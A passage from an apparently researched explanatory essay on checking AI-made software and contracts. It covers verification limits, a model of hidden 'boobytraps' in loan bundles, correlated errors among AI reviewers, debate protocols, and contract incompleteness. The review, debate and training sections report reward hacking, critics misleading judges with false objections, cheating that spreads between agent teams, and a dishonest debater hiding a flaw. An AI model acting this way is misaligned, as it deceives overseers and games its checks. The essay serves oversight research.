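Compilers provide longer-running evidence. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs found during three years of testing with the testing tool Csmith. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One was CompCert, which has a formally verified core, but its bugs were in the unverified part that first reads the program. According to *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the researchers spent about six years of processor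 time looking for bugs in the verified optimisation steps and found none.

A buyer of "verified" software should ask which parts the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest. It often makes sense to verify the parts where a fault would do the most damage and test their connections to the rest.

### What is hard to put in a specification

Some qualities, such as usability, are difficult to specify. A specification can require that every button work from the keyboard, but not that a new employee will understand what the buttons do. A company can test this by watching people try the software, but its findings apply only to people like those it watched. The owner of the project in *Software 2.0* ignores most of the code, but still checks whether the instructions make sense and whether other programmers could use the result.

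Maintainability is harder to measure because it depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet. Lattner notes that good design is difficult to quantify and asks who will maintain all the new AI-written software. As Carlini's compiler grew, he tried hard to remove its remaining limits, but new features and fixes often broke something else. The tests could detect these failures but did not show him how to organise the code to prevent them.

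Fitness for purpose means that software suits the job people have for it. The copy of SQLite built with Claude's compiler gave correct results, but it took two hours to do ten seconds' work, so few people would use it. Someone who notices such a problem can add a time limit to the specification, but until then a verifier won't detect it.

People may also disagree about what the software is for. De Moura accepts that the specification of a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic, and argues that publishing the specification at least lets everyone see what was chosen. A proof could show that a voting program counts every valid ballot exactly once, but people would still have to decide whether a ballot with a smudged cross is valid.

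## Can a flaw be hidden where no affordable check will find it?

The bugs in Claude's C compiler were accidents, and random test programs found many of them. But someone who profits from a fault can choose where to put it. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) studied a bank that does this when it sells bundles of loans. They argue that buyers may be unable to detect the placement even if they can see the full contents of every bundle.

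### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, and one used car in five is a "lemon", which looks fine but is worth nothing. Buyers can't tell the difference, so they will pay at most $800. Owners who know their cars work won't sell at that price, so soon only lemons are for sale and nobody buys.

Trade can continue if owners need the cash. An owner who values her working car at $200 less than buyers do will accept $800. Economists use the term "lemon cost" for the difference in valuation needed for a sale.

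Bundling loans can reduce this cost. A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, published in 2011, gives the example of a bank with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000 if defaults are independent. If the default rate is actually 15% and only the bank knows it, the whole pool is worth $5 million less, but the buyer loses only about $150,000 on average. This kind of product is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

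### Loading a few bundles

A large bank sells many bundles of loans and decides which loans go into each. In Arora and colleagues' simplest model, loans come in classes, such as loans to similar borrowers in one region. Loans in good classes default half the time, and loans in lemon classes always default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there might be. Each bundle pays a fixed sum, or nothing if too many of its loans default.

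Suppose the bank packs 10 million loans into 1,000 bundles of 10,000, and 30,000 of the loans are lemons. In a bundle without lemons, about 5,000 loans default, with a standard deviation of 50. Each bundle pays unless more than 5,150 of its loans default, which is three standard deviations above that average, so a bundle without lemons fails to pay about 0.1% of the time.

If the bank spreads the lemons evenly, each bundle gets 30, and about three of the 1,000 bundles fail. If it puts 600 lemons into each of 50 bundles, those bundles average 5,300 defaults and nearly all of them fail. About 51 bundles now fail in total, although the bank has sold the same loans. The bank profits if buyers paid the price of honestly packed bundles. Arora and colleagues call the loaded bundles a "boobytrap".

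Lemons make up only 6% of each loaded bundle. For a bundle of *D* loans, the researchers set the threshold at (*D* + 3√*D*)/2 defaults and add 6√*D* lemons, which raises the chance of failure from about 0.2% to 99.8%. Larger bundles need a smaller share of lemons because √*D* grows more slowly than *D*, so 0.6% would be enough in a bundle of a million loans.

### The bundles as a network

We can draw the bundles as a row of dots and the loan classes as a second row below. A line joins a bundle to a class if the bundle contains a loan from it. Suppose the 10 million loans come in a million classes of ten, so that 3,000 classes are lemons, and each bundle takes its loans from 10,000 different classes.

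If the bank packs the loans at random, about 1,500 lines should connect any given 50 bundles to the 3,000 lemon classes. The loaded bundles have 30,000 lines to those classes. The trap is therefore an unusually dense part of the network, and looking for it is known as the planted dense subgraph problem.

Buyers can't count the lines to the lemon classes, because they don't know which classes those are. Examining every possible group of 50 bundles would mean checking about 10^85 groups. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check them all and would not be fooled, because random packing almost never produces such a trap.

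This example is small enough that a computer could find the trap by comparing all 499,500 pairs of bundles, since two ordinary bundles have about 100 classes in common and two loaded ones have about 200. Arora and colleagues review this method and several stronger ones, such as counting short loops in the network. They then look for sizes at which every known fast method fails, because chance variation hides the extra overlap between loaded bundles.

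### What the researchers assumed and proved

Let there be *N* classes and *M* bundles, each with *D* loans. Up to 2*n* classes are lemons, and a trap consists of *m* bundles with *d* lemon loans each. There are two ways to draw the network:

- The honest way is to join every bundle to *D* classes at random.
- The rigged way is to pick *m* bundles and 2*n* classes at random, give each chosen bundle *d* lines to the chosen classes, and draw the other lines at random.

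The researchers assume that no polynomial-time method can distinguish the two kinds of network noticeably better than guessing, provided the sizes meet certain conditions. One is that (*md*²/*n*)² grows more slowly than *MD*²/*N*. Counting loops would reveal a trap larger or denser than this allows.

Nobody has proved this assumption, but Arora and colleagues proved what follows if it is true. The table gives the lemon cost, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms, for buyers who can rule out a trap and for those who can't.

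| What the bank sells | Buyers can rule out a trap | Buyers can't |
|---|---|---|
| Separate loans | *n* | *n* |
| All-or-nothing bundles | *n* × *N*/(*M*√*D*) | *n* × √(*N*/*M*) |
| Bundles that pay less with each further default | *n* × *N*/(*MD*) | *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| An all-or-nothing bundle of such bundles | close to 0 | *N*/4 |

The last row is for a bundle made of all-or-nothing bundles, and *N*/4 is the full amount it promises to pay. When there are more classes than bundles, a hidden trap also makes ordinary all-or-nothing bundles cost more than separate loans.

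Honest banks lose money too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap have to assume there is one. Arora and colleagues calculate the loss for a seller who values loans at 90% of their worth in cash and a tenth of whose loan classes are lemons. The seller loses 6.2% of the portfolio's lemon-free value by selling the loans separately, and 1% by selling a single well-designed CDO. If the seller uses many CDOs, the estimated loss is 2.3% when buyers can check for traps and 8.5% when they can't, close to the 9% lost by selling nothing.

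These results describe what happens as the market grows without limit. One of the paper's examples uses *M* = *n* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *m* = *N*^0.7 and *d* = 6√*D*. This makes (*md*²/*n*)² equal to 1,296 × *N*^0.4 and *MD*²/*N* equal to *N*^0.4, so the example narrowly misses the paper's condition, which requires the first quantity to be smaller than the second. Reducing *m* to *N*^0.6 fixes this, but only when there are more than about 4 × 10^15 classes, so the example can't show that a trap would stay hidden in a market of realistic size. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters are difficult to compare with those of real products.

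### How solid is the assumption?

When the paper first appeared, Mike Trick objected that computers can often solve problems that are hard in theory. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replied that the paper does not rely on worst-case hardness. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some inputs, which may be rare. A bank needs traps that are hard to find in typical, randomly drawn networks, and even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish that such traps exist.

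*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) explains that much of the evidence for typical-case hardness consists of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail. One kind is the low-degree test, which combines counts of small patterns in the network. According to *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026), these tests have correctly predicted when many problems become hard, including the planted dense subgraph problem. But the general rule that other fast algorithms can do no better is still a conjecture, and *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refutes one form of it.

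The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove the assumption. The hypothesis concerned the worst cases of 3-SAT, and Arora and colleagues did not rely on it. The new algorithm is also far slower than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

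Hidden-pattern problems can also be hard enough to be useful without taking exponential time. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025) base an encryption scheme partly on a related problem, in which every pair of points in the hidden group is joined. They assume a difficulty of *n*^(log^α *n*) for a network of *n* points, with α between 0 and 1. For a million points, that is less than about 2^400, far below the 2^1,000,000 possible subsets of the points.

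Some other claims about dense subgraphs did lose support. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023) cites a hardness result for a related problem that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that such results may still be true but now need a different argument.

The refutation is also a reason to be cautious about hardness assumptions. Bill Gasarch points out in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm are not mathematical evidence that none exists. People or AI systems might still find a fast way to detect planted dense subgraphs.

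### Why the maker's motives matter

Random sampling finds faults scattered through a list, as long as someone can recognise each one. In the rigged portfolio, no single loan looks wrong to a buyer, because the fault lies in which loans appear together. A careless bank that packed its loans at random would almost never create this pattern, but a bank that profited from it might create it deliberately. An auditor therefore needs to know the size of the material, who arranged it, what they knew and how they stood to gain.

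None of this means that AI-made contracts contain hidden flaws. The argument about loans depends on a seller with private information, many bundles that draw on the same classes, and payments that depend on how many loans default. A long supply contract may have none of these features, and no similar result exists for contracts in general. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a long contract may also have nothing to gain from hiding a flaw.

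There is little direct evidence even from finance. In 2010, US regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs and an investor betting against mortgages had together chosen particularly bad ones for a product called Abacus, and that Goldman had hidden how they were chosen. Two banks that bought parts of it lost almost $1 billion within months. Hiding how the mortgages were chosen doesn't require a hidden pattern across many bundles. Arora and colleagues warn that their theory would be hard to test on past sales, because there is no public record of each firm's trades.

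### Removing the gain from hiding

Simpler products limit the damage. If a bundle's payment falls gradually as more loans default, each extra lemon can cost the buyer at most the value of one loan, so a bank gains less by adding just enough lemons to push a bundle past a threshold. Buyers can also refuse bundles made of other bundles, where the table shows the largest difference between honest and rigged packing.

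Buyers could also demand a certificate that the network has no dense part, but there is no known short proof of this for an arbitrary network. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, avoids this problem by having the bank follow a fixed packing plan that mathematicians have already proved safe. The buyer only has to check that the bank followed the plan.

The plan is a type of network called an expander, in which any small group of classes is joined to almost as many different bundles as possible. If each class appears in ten bundles, 20 lemon classes will be spread over nearly 200. The bank can still choose which loans go where in the plan, but it can't crowd the lemons into a few bundles. But this guarantee holds only if the number of lemon classes, times the number of bundles each appears in, is smaller than the total number of bundles. It would not apply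 to the example above, which has 3,000 lemon classes in ten bundles each and only 1,000 bundles.

Zuckerman explains that telling the bank to pack loans at random is not enough. If the bank generates the packing from the current time, for instance, it can try many different times and use the most profitable result. A trusted public source of random numbers would prevent this, though banks often have other constraints on which loans they can combine.

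Another option Arora and colleagues consider is to fine the seller heavily if someone finds a dense part after the loans have paid or defaulted. Finding it is easier by then, but not always possible. If lemon classes have default rates between 50% and 80%, and good classes between 20% and 80%, about half the good classes will look like lemons even afterwards. Another drawback is that a fine equal to the product's price would let anyone who knew of a dense part wait to see how the loans performed before deciding whether to cancel the deal.

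A warranty on results avoids the need to search for a trap. In the 1,000-bundle example, the bank could promise to compensate buyers if more than ten bundles fail. With honest packing, about three would fail, and the chance of more than ten failing is less than 1 in 1,000. With the trap, the bank would have to pay for about 40. But a recession could make many honest bundles fail at once, and the bank might then be unable to pay. Banks already tend to keep the part of a CDO that takes the first losses, which buyers often treat as a kind of warranty. Arora and colleagues found that, in their model, keeping this part does not remove the bank's incentive to set a trap.

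## Can AI systems do the checking on people's behalf?

Most AI-made work comes without a warranty to compensate buyers for hidden faults, so someone has to look for them. People increasingly give that job to another AI system, which can read a large program in minutes and return a short report. The report's reliability depends on how much the reviewer misses and whether it misses the same faults as the system that did the work.

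### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring people to review routine changes. Teams review code to find defects, keep its style consistent, share knowledge and keep colleagues aware of what is changing. Monperrus thinks AI agents can serve each purpose at least as well as people, and more cheaply. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, while a human reviewer often looks only at the changed lines. It can also write an explanation of every change for the rest of the team. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus cites studies at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and rarely caught deep errors in logic.

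Monperrus calls it a dead end to have AI write code and people approve it, because the code looks plausible and passes its tests, so approval becomes a formality, and the queue of changes to review grows as fast as the agents can write. Monperrus would let an independent agent approve most changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. He et al. studied a company where AI tools were already reviewing most pull requests by April 2026.

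Some evidence supports him. In *Broken by Default* (2026), AI models reviewed code they had written and a solver had proved vulnerable. They spotted the problem in 70 of 89 cases. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. One AI reviewer found an apparently serious error in raw code that, a scientist remarked, a human referee would not have opened. Another scientist confirmed an AI reviewer's finding by asking a second AI system to check it.

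But Monperrus reports no experiment of his own, and much of his evidence concerns how well agents fix bugs on a benchmark called SWE-bench. Judging a fix is a different task, and some bad fixes pass the benchmark's own tests.

### What one AI reviewer misses

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on those bad fixes. They took 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of every case showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, and could run the code and write their own tests.

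The three models accepted 45%, 49% and 51% of the wrong changes at high effort, and between 65% and 78% at low effort. They rejected a correct change in only 27 of 315 reviews. The 810 reviews cost about $33.

Suppose one in six proposed code changes is wrong. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong changes and nearly all the right ones would cut the share of accepted changes that are wrong from about 17% to 8 or 9%. That is well worth a few cents per change, but a team that relied on this reviewer alone would still merge a lot of faulty code.

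The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter tests may require something that wasn't in the original bug report. Without those cases, the data no longer show that more effort helps. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool.

### What a second reviewer adds

Monperrus recommends using several agents and requiring them to agree. But Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it.

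In the first section's example, two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and 1% get past both if their misses are unrelated. Now suppose that for half of the faults, the checkers miss exactly the same ones, and for the other half, their misses are unrelated. The share that gets past both is then half of 10% plus half of 1%, which is 5.5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If each checker misses a share *p* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 10%:

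| Correlation between misses | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

When Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 openly available models to judge true and false statements, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25. They also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. Pairing classifiers for models from different families reduced the correlation, but had little effect on how many false statements both accepted. The formula shows why reducing each checker's miss rate can help more than reducing the correlation. From a joint miss rate of 5.5%, halving the correlation reduces joint misses to 3.3%, while halving each checker's own miss rate reduces them to 2.6%.

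Other studies find substantial overlap in models' errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

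*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so on ambiguous sentences some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

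These tests all use short questions, and the correlation may be different for faults in a long program. A company could measure it by planting known faults in its own code. If it planted 200 faults and two reviewers each missed 20, both would be expected to miss the same two by chance. If both missed the same 11, the correlation would be 0.5. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar experiment. It also notes that public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change, so outsiders usually can't tell whether two reviewers were different models.

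Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. But the method can't distinguish two models that both get the answers backwards from two that are right, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

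### Does it help to use a different model?

For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Some of the records are incomplete, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

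The order can matter too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer then either kept it or replaced it, without being able to run it. The table shows how many of the final programs were correct:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
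|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's reviews greatly improved Codex's programs, but Claude working alone did slightly better than that combination, at about half the cost. A reviewer that could only comment would do less damage, because people could ignore its bad advice.

A reviewer needs knowledge of a rule to catch a breach of it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how obscure the subject was. One function used the wrong method to estimate a figure, such as an interest rate, between two known values. In all five reviews, the AI reviewer judged the calculation correct and raised a different concern. Adding models from other families did not solve the problem. Each experiment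 had only five functions, but it is plausible that the remedy is for somebody who knows the rule to write it down.

Bhati proposes combining different kinds of evidence. A risky change might need tests written by people, a search for known security problems, approval by whoever owns that part of the program, and a trial release to a few users. Some of these checks follow fixed rules, as the independent checkers for Lean proofs do, so they are unlikely to miss the same errors a language model misses. Bhati would require much less evidence for a small edit to the documentation.

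### Settling disagreements through debate

When two AI systems disagree about a large program, a person who can't read it still has to decide which system to believe. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two AI systems debate a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system lays out the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a piece of shared code called a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different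 version. A person can then check which version the company runs without reading the rest of the code. If the debaters halve the disputed part each round, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that the honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In one version, the first debater writes out its whole argument, the second points to a supposed mistake, and a person checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

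Their main example is a contract drafted by AI. The drafting system would explain why every passage is right, its opponent would challenge one explanation, and a lawyer would judge that explanation. For the 1,000-clause contract in the first section, the explanations might have to cover 499,500 pairs of clauses, but the lawyer would have to look at only one pair.

People don't always agree, so the researchers also proved a version in which human answers vary. The number of judgements it needs grows with the square of *K*, which measures how far the final answer can shift when the individual judgements shift slightly. The method therefore needs many more judgements when an argument is sensitive to small changes in each step. Even with *K* = 1, the constants are so large that the published protocol calls for about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The result establishes how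 the work grows with the length of an argument, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure.

A more basic limit is that a person must be able, in principle, to check the full argument. The second debater must also accurately predict how people would judge each step. If people would endorse a bad clause after careful thought, debate won't reveal the mistake.

### Flaws that neither side can find

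Debaters could handle harder problems if they stated broad claims and expanded only the disputed ones, rather than writing out the whole argument. But this lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. If it guesses, it will probably pick a range with no factor and lose.

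Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the second, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. At the end, a person judges who was right.

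If one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't show that any of these figures is far off, and it gets almost no reward. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An error in their first definition made the main theorem wrong, and the current version of the paper, dated July 2026, corrects it.

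With this protection, an honest prover can also lose if its argument is too fragile, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims would change its conclusion a lot. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers the first debater counted as support don't support it. If the second debater checks 16 of the papers counted as support, chosen at random, it has about a 99% chance of finding a mistake. If the first debater had instead said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, a single mistake would overturn that conclusion, and the second debater might have to check all 50 to find it.

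Li and colleagues therefore let the second debater win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the second debater picks a smaller claim at random, and the debate continues on that claim. Unlike the 2025 method, this one works for each question, not only on average. If every claim rests on 99 others, there are 9.5 billion claims five levels down. With the two-thirds majorities in the example, about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim.

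The researchers also proved that no method can do fundamentally better unless it uses more information about how people make judgements. An argument gets no saving if one false step would overturn it. Most mathematical proofs are like this, so debate is better suited to questions that people settle by weighing a lot of evidence.

### Experiments with people and weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested debate with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement before and after reading one debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

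The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Even after the debate, people did only slightly better than a coin toss. On related questions the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Groups whose votes were weighted did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

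*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. A single criticism worked as well as a longer exchange. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

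Debate may be more useful for training AI models than for judging finished work. A model trained to satisfy a weaker AI judge can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, a form of reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this while training a model on mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. When they trained a critic alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers for training.

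The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time. A 150-word limit fixed this, but it may leave the critic too little room to explain a complicated flaw.

### Training AI to be easier to check

An older approach trains the system that does the work to make its reasoning easier to follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a prover-verifier game, in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a small one, the verifier, judges them. The researchers trained the prover both to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and to get wrong ones past it. The verifier learned from both. As the models' training went on, people with little time to check became more accurate at judging the honest solutions but worse at spotting the deceptive ones.

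Elasky and colleagues point out that this training rewards reasoning that is easy to follow, which can still lead to a false conclusion. Later work put more weight on criticism. According to Li and colleagues, Shao and others used a related method in 2025 to train mathematics models on a large scale, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising that criticism. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which the model's answers improved, but its critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

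Training AI systems to write readably has not become a general solution. The first Riemann proof was 17 million lines long and had no comments, but Lean's kernel could still check it.

### Where there is no score to check against

AI systems do well at research when they can measure their own progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic, describes AI agents that did alignment research, looking for ways to make AI models behave as people intend. According to the paper, the agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For each failure, the agents could try a method, see whether the score improved, and discard the method if it didn't.

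AI systems have no such score when they must judge whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

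Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (2026) reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, the differences between models may be luck. But a model's success on measurable tasks is clearly a poor guide to how well it will judge an untried proposal.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

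Agents that work together can pick up each other's faults, so the correlation between two checkers can change, although the calculation of what a second opinion adds treats it as fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected instead did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

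A company that tests each agent separately could therefore badly underestimate how often its agents will cheat as a team. Vaid's agents were carrying out tasks rather than reviewing them, so the effect on reviewers may be weaker. But Song describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers who could see previous reviewers' conclusions simply agreed with them. Hiding earlier verdicts from each new reviewer is easy and removes at least one way for a mistake to spread.

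## Will AI make contracts longer than anyone can read?

An AI reviewer can look for conflicts between two clauses of a contract, but many disputes are about events that no clause covers. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what happens in some possible situations. AI could fill many of these gaps cheaply, but someone would then have to read a longer contract.

### Why contracts have gaps

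Covering a risk in a contract takes time and money. Suppose a mill agrees to supply a bakery with flour. To cover the risk of a flood, someone has to foresee that one might close the road, the two sides have to agree on who bears the loss, and a lawyer has to write the clause. If flour arrives late, the mill may have to prove that the flood caused the delay and not a broken lorry.

Most of this effort is unnecessary. The University of Texas's *Readable Contracts, part 2* cites estimates that at most 9% of contracts lead to disputes and fewer than 0.1% to litigation. If a clause costs $200 to write and has a 1% chance of preventing a $10,000 dispute, it saves only $100 on average, so the parties are better off leaving it out.

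Contracts can't list every case. Twenty events that may or may not happen can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A contract with one line for each combination would fill about 21,000 pages. Thirty events have over a billion combinations.

Drafters therefore write general rules. A rule that cuts the price by 2% for each day's delay applies whatever else happens, and twenty such rules can cover all the combinations as long as the events don't affect one another. But they often do, as when a flood both delays the flour and raises its price. Drafters also use broad standards such as "reasonable efforts". A standard can cover events that nobody foresaw, but someone has to decide later what it requires.

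### What cheaper drafting should change

If AI cuts the cost of the $200 clause to $20, the clause becomes worth writing. But Thompson (2024) points out in *AI and the law* that AI also makes lawsuits cheaper. If the dispute would cost only $1,000, the clause saves $10 on average, which is less than the $20 it costs to write, so the parties are again better off leaving it out. Thompson concludes that the overall effect is uncertain. He expects more complete contracts for large building projects, where almost any problem is expensive, and less complete ones for mass consumer goods.

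In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) study how precise a contract should be. In one version of their model, a purchaser pays a contractor according to effort and needs evidence of that effort. To be able to tell two levels of effort apart, the purchaser pays front-end costs before the work, to foresee cases and draft terms, and back-end costs afterwards, to gather proof.

Any front-end cost limits how many levels are worth defining. When the purchaser splits a range of effort in two, the benefit depends on the cube of the range's width, while the cost depends on its square. For a range half as wide, the benefit is an eighth as large but the cost is a quarter as large, so eventually another split costs more than it gains. Except in extreme cases, back-end costs alone don't limit the number of levels, because the purchaser pays them only for work the contractor does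 and can allow for them when deciding what work to ask for.

In this version, the best number of levels differs by at most one from 1 + *β*²/(12*ακ*), where *κ* is the front-end cost of telling two levels apart, *β* measures how quickly extra effort gets harder, and *α* measures how much a contractor's costs depend on its productivity. With *α* = *β* = 1 and *κ* = 1/32, four levels are best. If AI cut *κ* to a tenth of that, the best number would be 27 or 28.

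The formula doesn't include the value of the work, which may help explain why even billion-dollar contracts use phrases such as "best efforts". Corrao and colleagues give car rental as an everyday example of a contract with few levels. Europcar charges British customers £0, £542, £694 or £738 for a dent in a small car's front bumper, with the charge rising at 2, 5 and 15 centimetres.

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, applies the model to AI and reasons that contracts should become more complete when drafting costs almost nothing. But he doubts that a court would accept an AI agent's logs and explanations as proof. In the model, the purchaser can always get proof at some price, but a real bakery may have no way to prove that the mill didn't try hard enough to find another lorry, and a more detailed clause wouldn't help.

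### How well AI drafts contracts

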